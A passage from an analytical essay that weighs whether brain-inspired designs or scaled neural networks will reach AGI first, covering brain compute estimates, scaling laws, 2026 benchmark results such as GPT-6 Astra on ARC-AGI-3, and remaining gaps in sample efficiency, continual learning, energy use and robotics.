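Defenders can also argue that none of these projects had a fair chance. The Thousand Brains Project's best-known outside grant, from the Gates Foundation, was about $2.7 million, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 alone cost over $100 million. Giving up on neural networks in 1995 because they lost to methods that needed fewer resources would have been a serious mistake. Nobody knows what Monty or the recursive cortical network would do with a thousand times the resources.

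This is a reasonable defence of work that has barely begun, but it has limits. Kurzweil had Google's computers and data, and his group still moved towards standard networks. Vicarious raised well over $100 million. Supporters of brain-based designs often say that copying the brain will save data and computing power, so their systems should compare best when every system has little of either. The recursive cortical network did have that advantage on tasks involving letters. HRM and TRM competed on nearly equal terms, and TRM won. It used four graphics processors for about three days on ARC-AGI and one for less than 36 hours on Sudoku.

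Money would be a better explanation if a brain-based system improved faster than a conventional one as both grew. A researcher could test this by training a system at several sizes, with and without the part based on the brain, and comparing the trends. Han's two-speed experiment comes closest, but he ran it at only one size.

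## Has more computing power done the work instead?

Most brain-based designs have had small budgets, while AI companies have spent billions of dollars giving ordinary neural networks more computing power. The results are relevant to two of the four premises. The third premise is that current or near-future hardware can train and run a system built on the brain's principles. Whether this is true depends on how much computation a brain does. The fourth is that no approach that ignores the brain's mechanisms will reach AGI sooner, and large neural networks are the strongest challenge to it.

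### How fast is a brain?

Researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work as a brain. They can't count the brain's operations directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic one step at a time.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports edges or movement in one patch of the scene, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each report. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, therefore put the retina's work at

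10⁶ patches × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec had previously scaled up by the number of neurons, and *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives that result as 10¹³.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to match the whole brain from larger parts of it. He reported that Watts's hearing software would need about 10¹¹ calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible contain about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10¹⁴. Another team's simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum used 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, so a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be safe.

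Both men assumed that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation for its size as the part he started from. They may also have underestimated how much computation that part needs. The retina anticipates movement, responds when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light level, none of which Moravec counted.

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods, one of which he applied to both the retina and the visual cortex:

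| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Model the signals between cells | Pulses arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina | Neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | A network that classifies pictures | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Apply a physical limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
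| Compare communication | Traffic between neurons and inside computers | From 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith relied most on the first method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses reach synapses each second. One FLOP per pulse covers a simple effect on the receiving cell, and 100 allows for complications, so the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

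This leaves out signals such as the neuropeptides that made predictions from the worm's wiring inaccurate. Carlsmith accepted that such signals may be important for what a brain does, but argued that they probably add little to the computing power needed, because they are slower than pulses, less precisely targeted, or less common.

The physical limit is looser. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

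20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

This would also be the limit on FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit. But a brain does not have to work through operations like a computer's, so Carlsmith did not treat the figure as a firm limit.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much, at less than 10 per cent. He stressed that he was estimating how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum, so a more efficient design might need less.

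One Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so by Carlsmith's central estimate it is fast enough to run a human-level mind. But it doesn't have enough memory if the program has to store a number for each synapse. At one byte each, the numbers for 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take 1,250 chips. AI companies have far more than that, so the premise about hardware looks plausible for running a finished program.

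### Thirty years of learning

Training is a separate test. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s reaches its early thirties after

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. The comparison with a human lifetime depends heavily on the brain's assumed speed:

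| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | One-fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 as much | 1/2,000 as much |

Throughout Carlsmith's main range, then, Grok 4 had more computation than a person gets by the age of thirty.

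This may mean that hardware has been good enough for years and that insight is missing. Moravec had expected a $10,000 computer to reach his lower estimate, 10¹³ operations a second, by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a chip costing about that much could do up to 10¹⁴, but nobody had human-level software to run on it. An essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, had raised the question of whether people would discover the "secret sauce" of AI only after the computing power for it had become cheap and plentiful. This reading supports the neuroscience route. If people learn so much with 10²⁴ FLOP, there is a way of learning that needs less computation, and the brain is the obvious place to look for it.

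The same numbers may instead mean that learning costs far more without evolution's head start. A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while most neural networks start from random weights. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated how much computation animals' nervous systems had done since the first neurons appeared:

10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

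The first number covers all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny. The total, 10⁴¹, is 10¹⁷ times the computation in one human lifetime, and no foreseeable computer could repeat it. Engineers should need much less, because evolution also had to produce teeth and immune systems and could not aim at intelligence. But even a hundred-trillionth of the total is 10²⁷, twice what Grok 4's training used.

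Because the genome is small, a person must learn most of what they know within one lifetime, as the first reading assumes. But evolution may still have needed an enormous search to find the brain's growth rules, so the genome's size doesn't settle which reading is right. Someone who could work out those rules by studying the brain would avoid repeating the search. That is the best argument for neuroscience under the second reading, though it assumes that people can work them out.

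The lifetime figure also does not show whether the work can be split among many chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Training a language model can be split this way because many chips can work on different texts at once. A person learns in order, and much of what a ten-year-old learns depends on what they learned at nine. If the brain's procedure requires that order, adding chips would speed it up much less.

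### Sutton's bitter lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, who had developed temporal-difference learning, published an essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first and is satisfying, but the program can't make good use of computing as it gets cheaper. Eventually a more general method overtakes it by using far more computation. Sutton thought that two kinds of method, search and learning, could keep improving as computation increased.

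His examples came from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to write down how people understand chess. The best Go programs later combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced systems that used features designed by engineers.

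Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied within days. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks, labelled the pictures, and built in an important assumption, that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. In his view, researchers had only moved their ingenuity to a different part of the job. He added that engineers could not count on computing to keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

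Brooks was right that human insight remained important, and the transformer is a good example. Its designers built in no rules of grammar, but they chose an architecture that thousands of processors can train at once. This fits a weaker version of Sutton's lesson, in which the most valuable insights are those that let a system use more computation.

Sutton's argument is a weaker objection to the neuroscience route than it may seem. He objected to building what people have already discovered into programs, and wanted programs that can make discoveries themselves. A learning algorithm from the neocortex would be the sort of general method he recommended. His argument does count against the recursive cortical network, whose makers built in much of what they knew about the shapes of letters. Byrnes's plan to copy the learning procedure without the knowledge avoids this objection if the procedure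 improves as much with extra computation as its competitors do.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the answer. They learn by imitating what people have written, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. R&D World reports that he praised Gary Marcus for persistently arguing about the limitations of language models, and describes this as a change of course. But Sutton's essay did not discuss language models, and his doubts are consistent with it.

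### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a network's error falls as engineers make it larger and train it on more data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for a paper published in 2022, and summarized the results as

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 stands for unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

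Their main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure for a human lifetime. The formula gives it an error of 1.94. With ten times the weights and ten times the text, training would take a hundred times as much computation and the error would be 1.81. The error therefore falls predictably, but it takes a hundredfold increase in computation to halve the part that can be removed, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Other researchers have since fitted the same data and got different constants, though the overall pattern is similar.

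These laws predict how well a model guesses text, and say nothing directly about what else it can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the two are closely linked. He describes modern AI as mostly a matter of training a predictor on a very large amount of data, with other techniques harnessing the intelligence that results. He published his company's measurements of log-perplexity, which is the same kind of error:

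log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports which abilities Pachocki associates with each level of prediction error. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became much stronger at mathematics and computer security. If these figures are natural logarithms, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.8 is equivalent to narrowing the choice from 2.7 equally likely next tokens to 2.2. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. This is a serious gap in the theory behind scaling, because a company can forecast its next model's error without knowing whether that model will be an AGI.

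Marcus has long argued that scaling would not be enough. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into scaling, which had failed to produce AGI. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, an observation about growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which held for decades but eventually broke down.

OpenAI's data partly support him for the period he was writing about. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress during that time came almost entirely from training models further after they had learned to predict text and from getting them to reason before answering.

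Prediction then began to improve quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still improves models.

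The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI measured all 13 models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The way models divide text into tokens also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons with the oldest models. But results on other tests have improved too, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

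### The record up to November 2026

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a curve to all the results at once:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, provided that other models' scores link those tests.

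GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. The first 24-point gain took 29 months, and the next took 15. Bogaart and colleagues say that progress has been faster since companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024 and that Fable 5.2 is above that trend too, though they caution that it is a single result.

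A model's overall score does not show how its performance varies by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 overall in an earlier edition of the index. Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Models have improved especially fast at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. Removing faulty problems can't explain most of this 90-point gain.

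Company figures still need checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score up to 98 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication, including a FrontierMath score for Fable 5.1 that fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent.

None of these gains required understanding how the cortex does mathematics. They are direct evidence against the fourth premise for the abilities the tests measure. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a research problem in mathematics has a definite answer that a program can often check, but much human work has no such answer.

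### How much of the gain came from algorithms?

Models improve because companies use more computation and because they find better ways to use it. If those better methods accounted for much of the improvement and came from neuroscience, neuroscience would deserve part of the credit.

Researchers usually combine computing power and better methods in a quantity called effective compute. A new method that reaches the same error with half the computation counts as doubling the computing power. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere analysed more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, methods become about 2.8 times more efficient each year. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive,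 Dario Amodei, guessed that the rate had risen to about four times a year.

Epoch has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. Taking 4.5 for that growth and 2.8 for better methods, the share of the growth in effective compute due to hardware and spending is

ln 4.5 / (ln 4.5 + ln 2.8) ≈ 59 per cent

With Amodei's guess of four, computation's share is 52 per cent. A more detailed analysis by Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to computation. Both simpler figures fall below that range, but computation's share is more than half in all of these estimates.

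Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT challenged this division of credit in 2025. The earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

Comparing models at different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Before transformers, many language programs used a recurrent network called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The two designs perform similarly when they are small, but the transformer gains more from each increase in computation. Let C be the amount of computation, as a multiple of the amount at which the two perform equally. If the LSTM's removable error falls as C^(−a) and the transformer's falls as C^(−b), where b is larger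 than a, then the LSTM needs C^(b/a − 1) times as much computation to match a transformer trained with C. If b is 10 per cent larger than a, the LSTM needs about four times as much computation when C is a million and about sixteen times as much when C is a trillion.

Allowing for this, Gundlach's team could explain a gain of nearly 7,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. It makes little sense to credit such a gain to algorithms or computation alone, because the better algorithm would have helped little without bigger computers. The result also gives some support to advocates of brain-based designs who complain that their systems have been tested only at small sizes. A brain-based design could look ordinary at the size of Monty or HRM and do much better at a million times that size, though nobody has evidence that one would.

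Neuroscience contributed very little to the gains that these studies measured, and none of the following advances depended on a discovery about neurons. The transformer came from machine translation. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 to stop error signals from fading as backpropagation carried them through many steps. Hoffmann's team trained hundreds of models to find a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

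Reasoning models come closer to the brain, because developers train them with rewards. In one widely used method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model answers the same question several times. The program scores each answer by how its reward r compares with the rest:

advantage = (r − average reward) / spread of the rewards

DeepSeek's method subtracts the average score from each answer's score, then makes the better-than-average answers more likely. The subtraction resembles the prediction error in dopamine neurons. But statisticians had a separate reason to subtract an average, since doing so makes noisy estimates steadier. DeepSeek's method also drops the learned forecast of reward that temporal-difference learning depends on.

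These studies don't measure what neuroscience contributed before 2012. LSTMs and transformers both descend from the artificial neuron of 1943, so comparing them can't show how much that idea contributed. The studies do show that engineers greatly improved neural networks in a decade without taking more ideas from the brain.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet divide up the causes of the 2026 acceleration in the same way. The company attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI systems automating research. It also says that AI has had meaningful input into the design of its latest models. If that input grows, engineering will speed up, and neuroscience would have to speed up too to reach artificial general intelligence first.

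### Has the other route already arrived?

Jensen Huang wrote on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and he credited Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If he is right, the fourth premise is false, because a route that does not follow the brain's mechanisms has reached AGI first.

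*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) covered an earlier, similar claim by Huang in March, which used a much easier definition of AGI. According to R&D World, Huang was thinking of an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He also has an obvious interest in saying that AGI has arrived. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that his September post promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution.

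Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in 2026 he had put himself at 70 to 80 per cent of the way there, and expected AGI to still be much better at some tasks than others.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is more cautious, even though Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one of two setups on that test of unfamiliar games. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

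AGI Society compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed and found that some had never been tried on it. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced, within days of the AGI claims, a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it.

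Marcus rejected the claim outright. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus favours a test of ten tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering an unfamiliar video game, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Success at eight would count as strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester objects that several of the tasks demand more than most people can do, so critics are raising the standard towards superintelligence. That objection is fair for the Pulitzer and Nobel tasks but weaker for the film and the game, which ordinary people manage easily.

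The fourth premise therefore fares differently under each definition:

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? | The fourth premise |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores on professional exams (Nvidia) | Probably | False |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown | Undecided |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Undecided |
| Eight of ten varied tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Marcus thinks not | Undecided |

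Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* gives the first two definitions. The first is too weak, because a person who could only pass exams would be of little use in most jobs. On its own standard, OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but only 41.4 per cent of those in AutomationBench. Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the models could not yet take over this work.

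The evidence for the neuroscience route is weaker than "undecided" suggests. All the systems in this dispute are large trained networks, and no system built from an understanding of the brain is a candidate under any of the four definitions. Doubts about language models don't support neuroscience either. Marcus, like Goertzel, wants hybrid designs with specialized parts, and his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein shapes and isn't meant to be general.

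The engineering route depends on a supply of computers that may not keep growing as fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. Training runs can't grow four or five times a year indefinitely if the chip supply grows more slowly. Companies would then have to rely more on better algorithms, and a learning method that needed only 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth far more to them than it would be now.

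## What do brains still do better, and would neuroscience supply it?

The strongest argument for the neuroscience route in late 2026 is that brains still do some things better than machines. They learn from far less material, keep learning for life, use very little power and can control a body in unfamiliar places. Supporters conclude that neuroscientists should find out how brains do this. The argument fails for any gap that engineers close first. It also depends on findings about how brains work, because everyone already knows that children learn from little, and engineers can aim for that without recording from neurons.

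### A hundred million words

A child hears and reads fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 12. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 270,000 times as much language.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The usual test presents a model with two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and checks whether it gives the correct one a higher probability. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, was trained on 100 million words and got about 86 per cent of a large set of such pairs right. Individual people score about 89 per cent.

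The gap is wider than those two figures suggest. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, find that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally perform below human level. They also point out that a model may read its text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's training text was speech addressed to children, and the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word contest used none.

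Small models also lack the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which makes large language models useful. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, could not get this to work reliably in models trained on so little text. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

The progress so far has come mostly from engineering. Charpentier and colleagues report that the best entries in 2025 changed the network's design or its training objective. One winner learned from a larger model's feedback. Another, described in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. Starting with simple text and moving on to harder text, the most popular idea borrowed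 from childhood, has not helped consistently. Training on real speech to children has also had mixed effects. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds Dutch and Chinese to the contest, which will show whether the successful methods depend on English.

Neuroscience might still explain why children need so little data to learn a language. But the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. If he is right, part of the explanation is what evolution built in, and a better learning rule alone would not supply that.

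### Learning an unfamiliar game

Sample efficiency also matters on a much smaller scale, when someone meets a new problem and has to work out what to do. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) released on 25 March 2026, consists of simple games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to experiment, infer the rules and carry what it learns to harder levels. The Decoder explains that the score depends on the square of the player's efficiency:

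score for a level = (human moves / player's moves)², up to a limit

A player that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline therefore scores 25 per cent. Only moves that change the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. The baseline was originally the second-best result among about ten people. ARC Prize later changed it to the median among people who finished the level, because one lucky run could set an unfair standard.

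The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100 per cent of the games means that each game was beaten by at least two people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public. On the 25 published games, testers finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game beat it, but only two of 14 beat another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

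AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing in six months. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37 per cent at launch, and a later table in R&D World shows Claude Opus 4.6 leading with 0.50 per cent. The summer's results come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Score in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
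| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's other score, 99.9 per cent, comes from a different test setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it grows long. In the standard setup, every company's model has the same plain interface and keeps only the notes it writes down.

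The difference is large because the games test memory as well as reasoning. OpenAI found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was losing its reasoning after every move, and that once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest part. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison requires the same setup for everyone. That is a good reason to compare companies on the standard setup, but the adapter is closer to how customers use the model. The Next Web admits that its coverage put Astra's 99.9 per cent next to Sol's 7.8, which came from the other setup.

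With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so Astra was beating the typical successful player. It kept compact notes in a kind of algebra, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next.

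Astra's run cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,360 attempts by people at the basic rate. Astra also had far more training before it played than any person has had. But the test was meant to measure how much new experience a player needs, and by that measure the gap has closed, at least in games with fixed rules. Nobody has attributed this to a discovery about the brain. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

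### Remembering after training

People learn new things without reviewing everything they already know. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed volunteers 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. The volunteers then saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before 92 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a new object, and about 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state.

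Language models can look things up and keep notes, but their weights normally stay fixed after training. In their 2025 test of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Google had just released a feature that gives its assistant access to a user's own data. Hassabis called this a first small step and said ideally the model itself would change over time.

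The obvious remedy, to keep adjusting the weights, tends to erase older skills because the same weights serve many purposes. One well-known answer did come from brain data. When mice learn something, some of their synapses grow and stay enlarged, which seems to protect the memory. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind gave a network similar protection by minimizing

loss = error on the new task + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

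Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ is how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. Weights that matter little to the old task can still change freely. With this method, one network learned several Atari games in turn, though it played them less well than separate networks did. Neuroscience contributed to the method, but nine years later the head of the same laboratory still calls the problem unsolved.

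In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google tried a network whose parts update at different rates. They compared this to the brain's slow and fast rhythms, and reported that the network scored better on language tasks than transformers of similar size. As with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the comparison doesn't show that the useful part came from the brain. Most of the practical progress has come from longer contexts, stored notes and summaries, which let a model use new experience without learning it permanently.

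### Twenty watts

A brain runs on about 20 watts. A Blackwell processor can draw around 1,000 watts, and Jensen Huang said OpenAI used 100,000 of them to train Astra. At that rate, they would draw about 100 megawatts together, as much as five million brains. In about three minutes, they would use as much energy as one brain uses in thirty years.

The energy gap is much smaller when a trained model answers a question. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the same answer. Google said the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year because of changes to its models, software and chips, but long reasoning tasks use far more energy than a typical request.

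ARC Prize also makes a harsher comparison, between the price of running Astra and the price of the electricity a person's brain uses, which is about 0.067 cents per game attempted at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. This comparison is unfair because the brain figure leaves out the rest of the body and the cost of raising and educating the player, while Astra's price covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity.

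Neuroscience may help chip designers more than programmers to improve energy efficiency. Neurons store and process information in the same place and are inactive most of the time, while conventional chips spend much of their energy moving numbers to and from memory. In December 2025 the start-up Unconventional AI raised $475 million to build computers closer to the brain's efficiency. But the neuroscience route is meant to produce software for hardware available now or soon, and that software would not have the energy savings that come from the brain's physical material. High energy use makes AGI expensive but not impossible, so this gap affects which route is fastest only if electricity runs short.

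### Dishes, doors and avocados

Robots can run and turn somersaults, but they still struggle with ordinary household chores. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested programs on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winner scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. People had already recorded 10,000 demonstrations of the tasks by operating the same simulated robot by remote control, so its body was not the main obstacle.

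Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, said in an April 2026 lecture that language models were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Hassabis, who counts physical skill as part of AGI, is almost as cautious about robots. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves out movement, so a program could qualify as AGI without being able to do any household task.

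Engineers have been making progress by training robots on demonstrations, often starting from models that already connect words with pictures. The gap in robotics is still the furthest from closing, and nobody knows whether more data will narrow it as it did for language. Brain researchers also make their most specific proposals about this gap.

### Byrnes: one part learns, another steers

Byrnes, who argues that building brain-like AGI is easier than understanding the whole brain, divides the brain into two parts by how they get their abilities. The learning part, which he estimates is about 96 per cent of the brain's volume, includes the neocortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. He thinks it starts with no useful knowledge, like a network with random weights. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions such as hunger, pain and an interest in faces. It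 supplies the rewards and alarms that direct the learning.

Evolution can build in a reaction to a loud noise, but it cannot specify in advance which neurons a child will use to represent "my friend is disappointed in me". Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to link such thoughts to inborn reactions. A simple cue, such as an angry face, triggers a reaction, and other circuits learn which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before it. Later, the thought alone can trigger the reaction.

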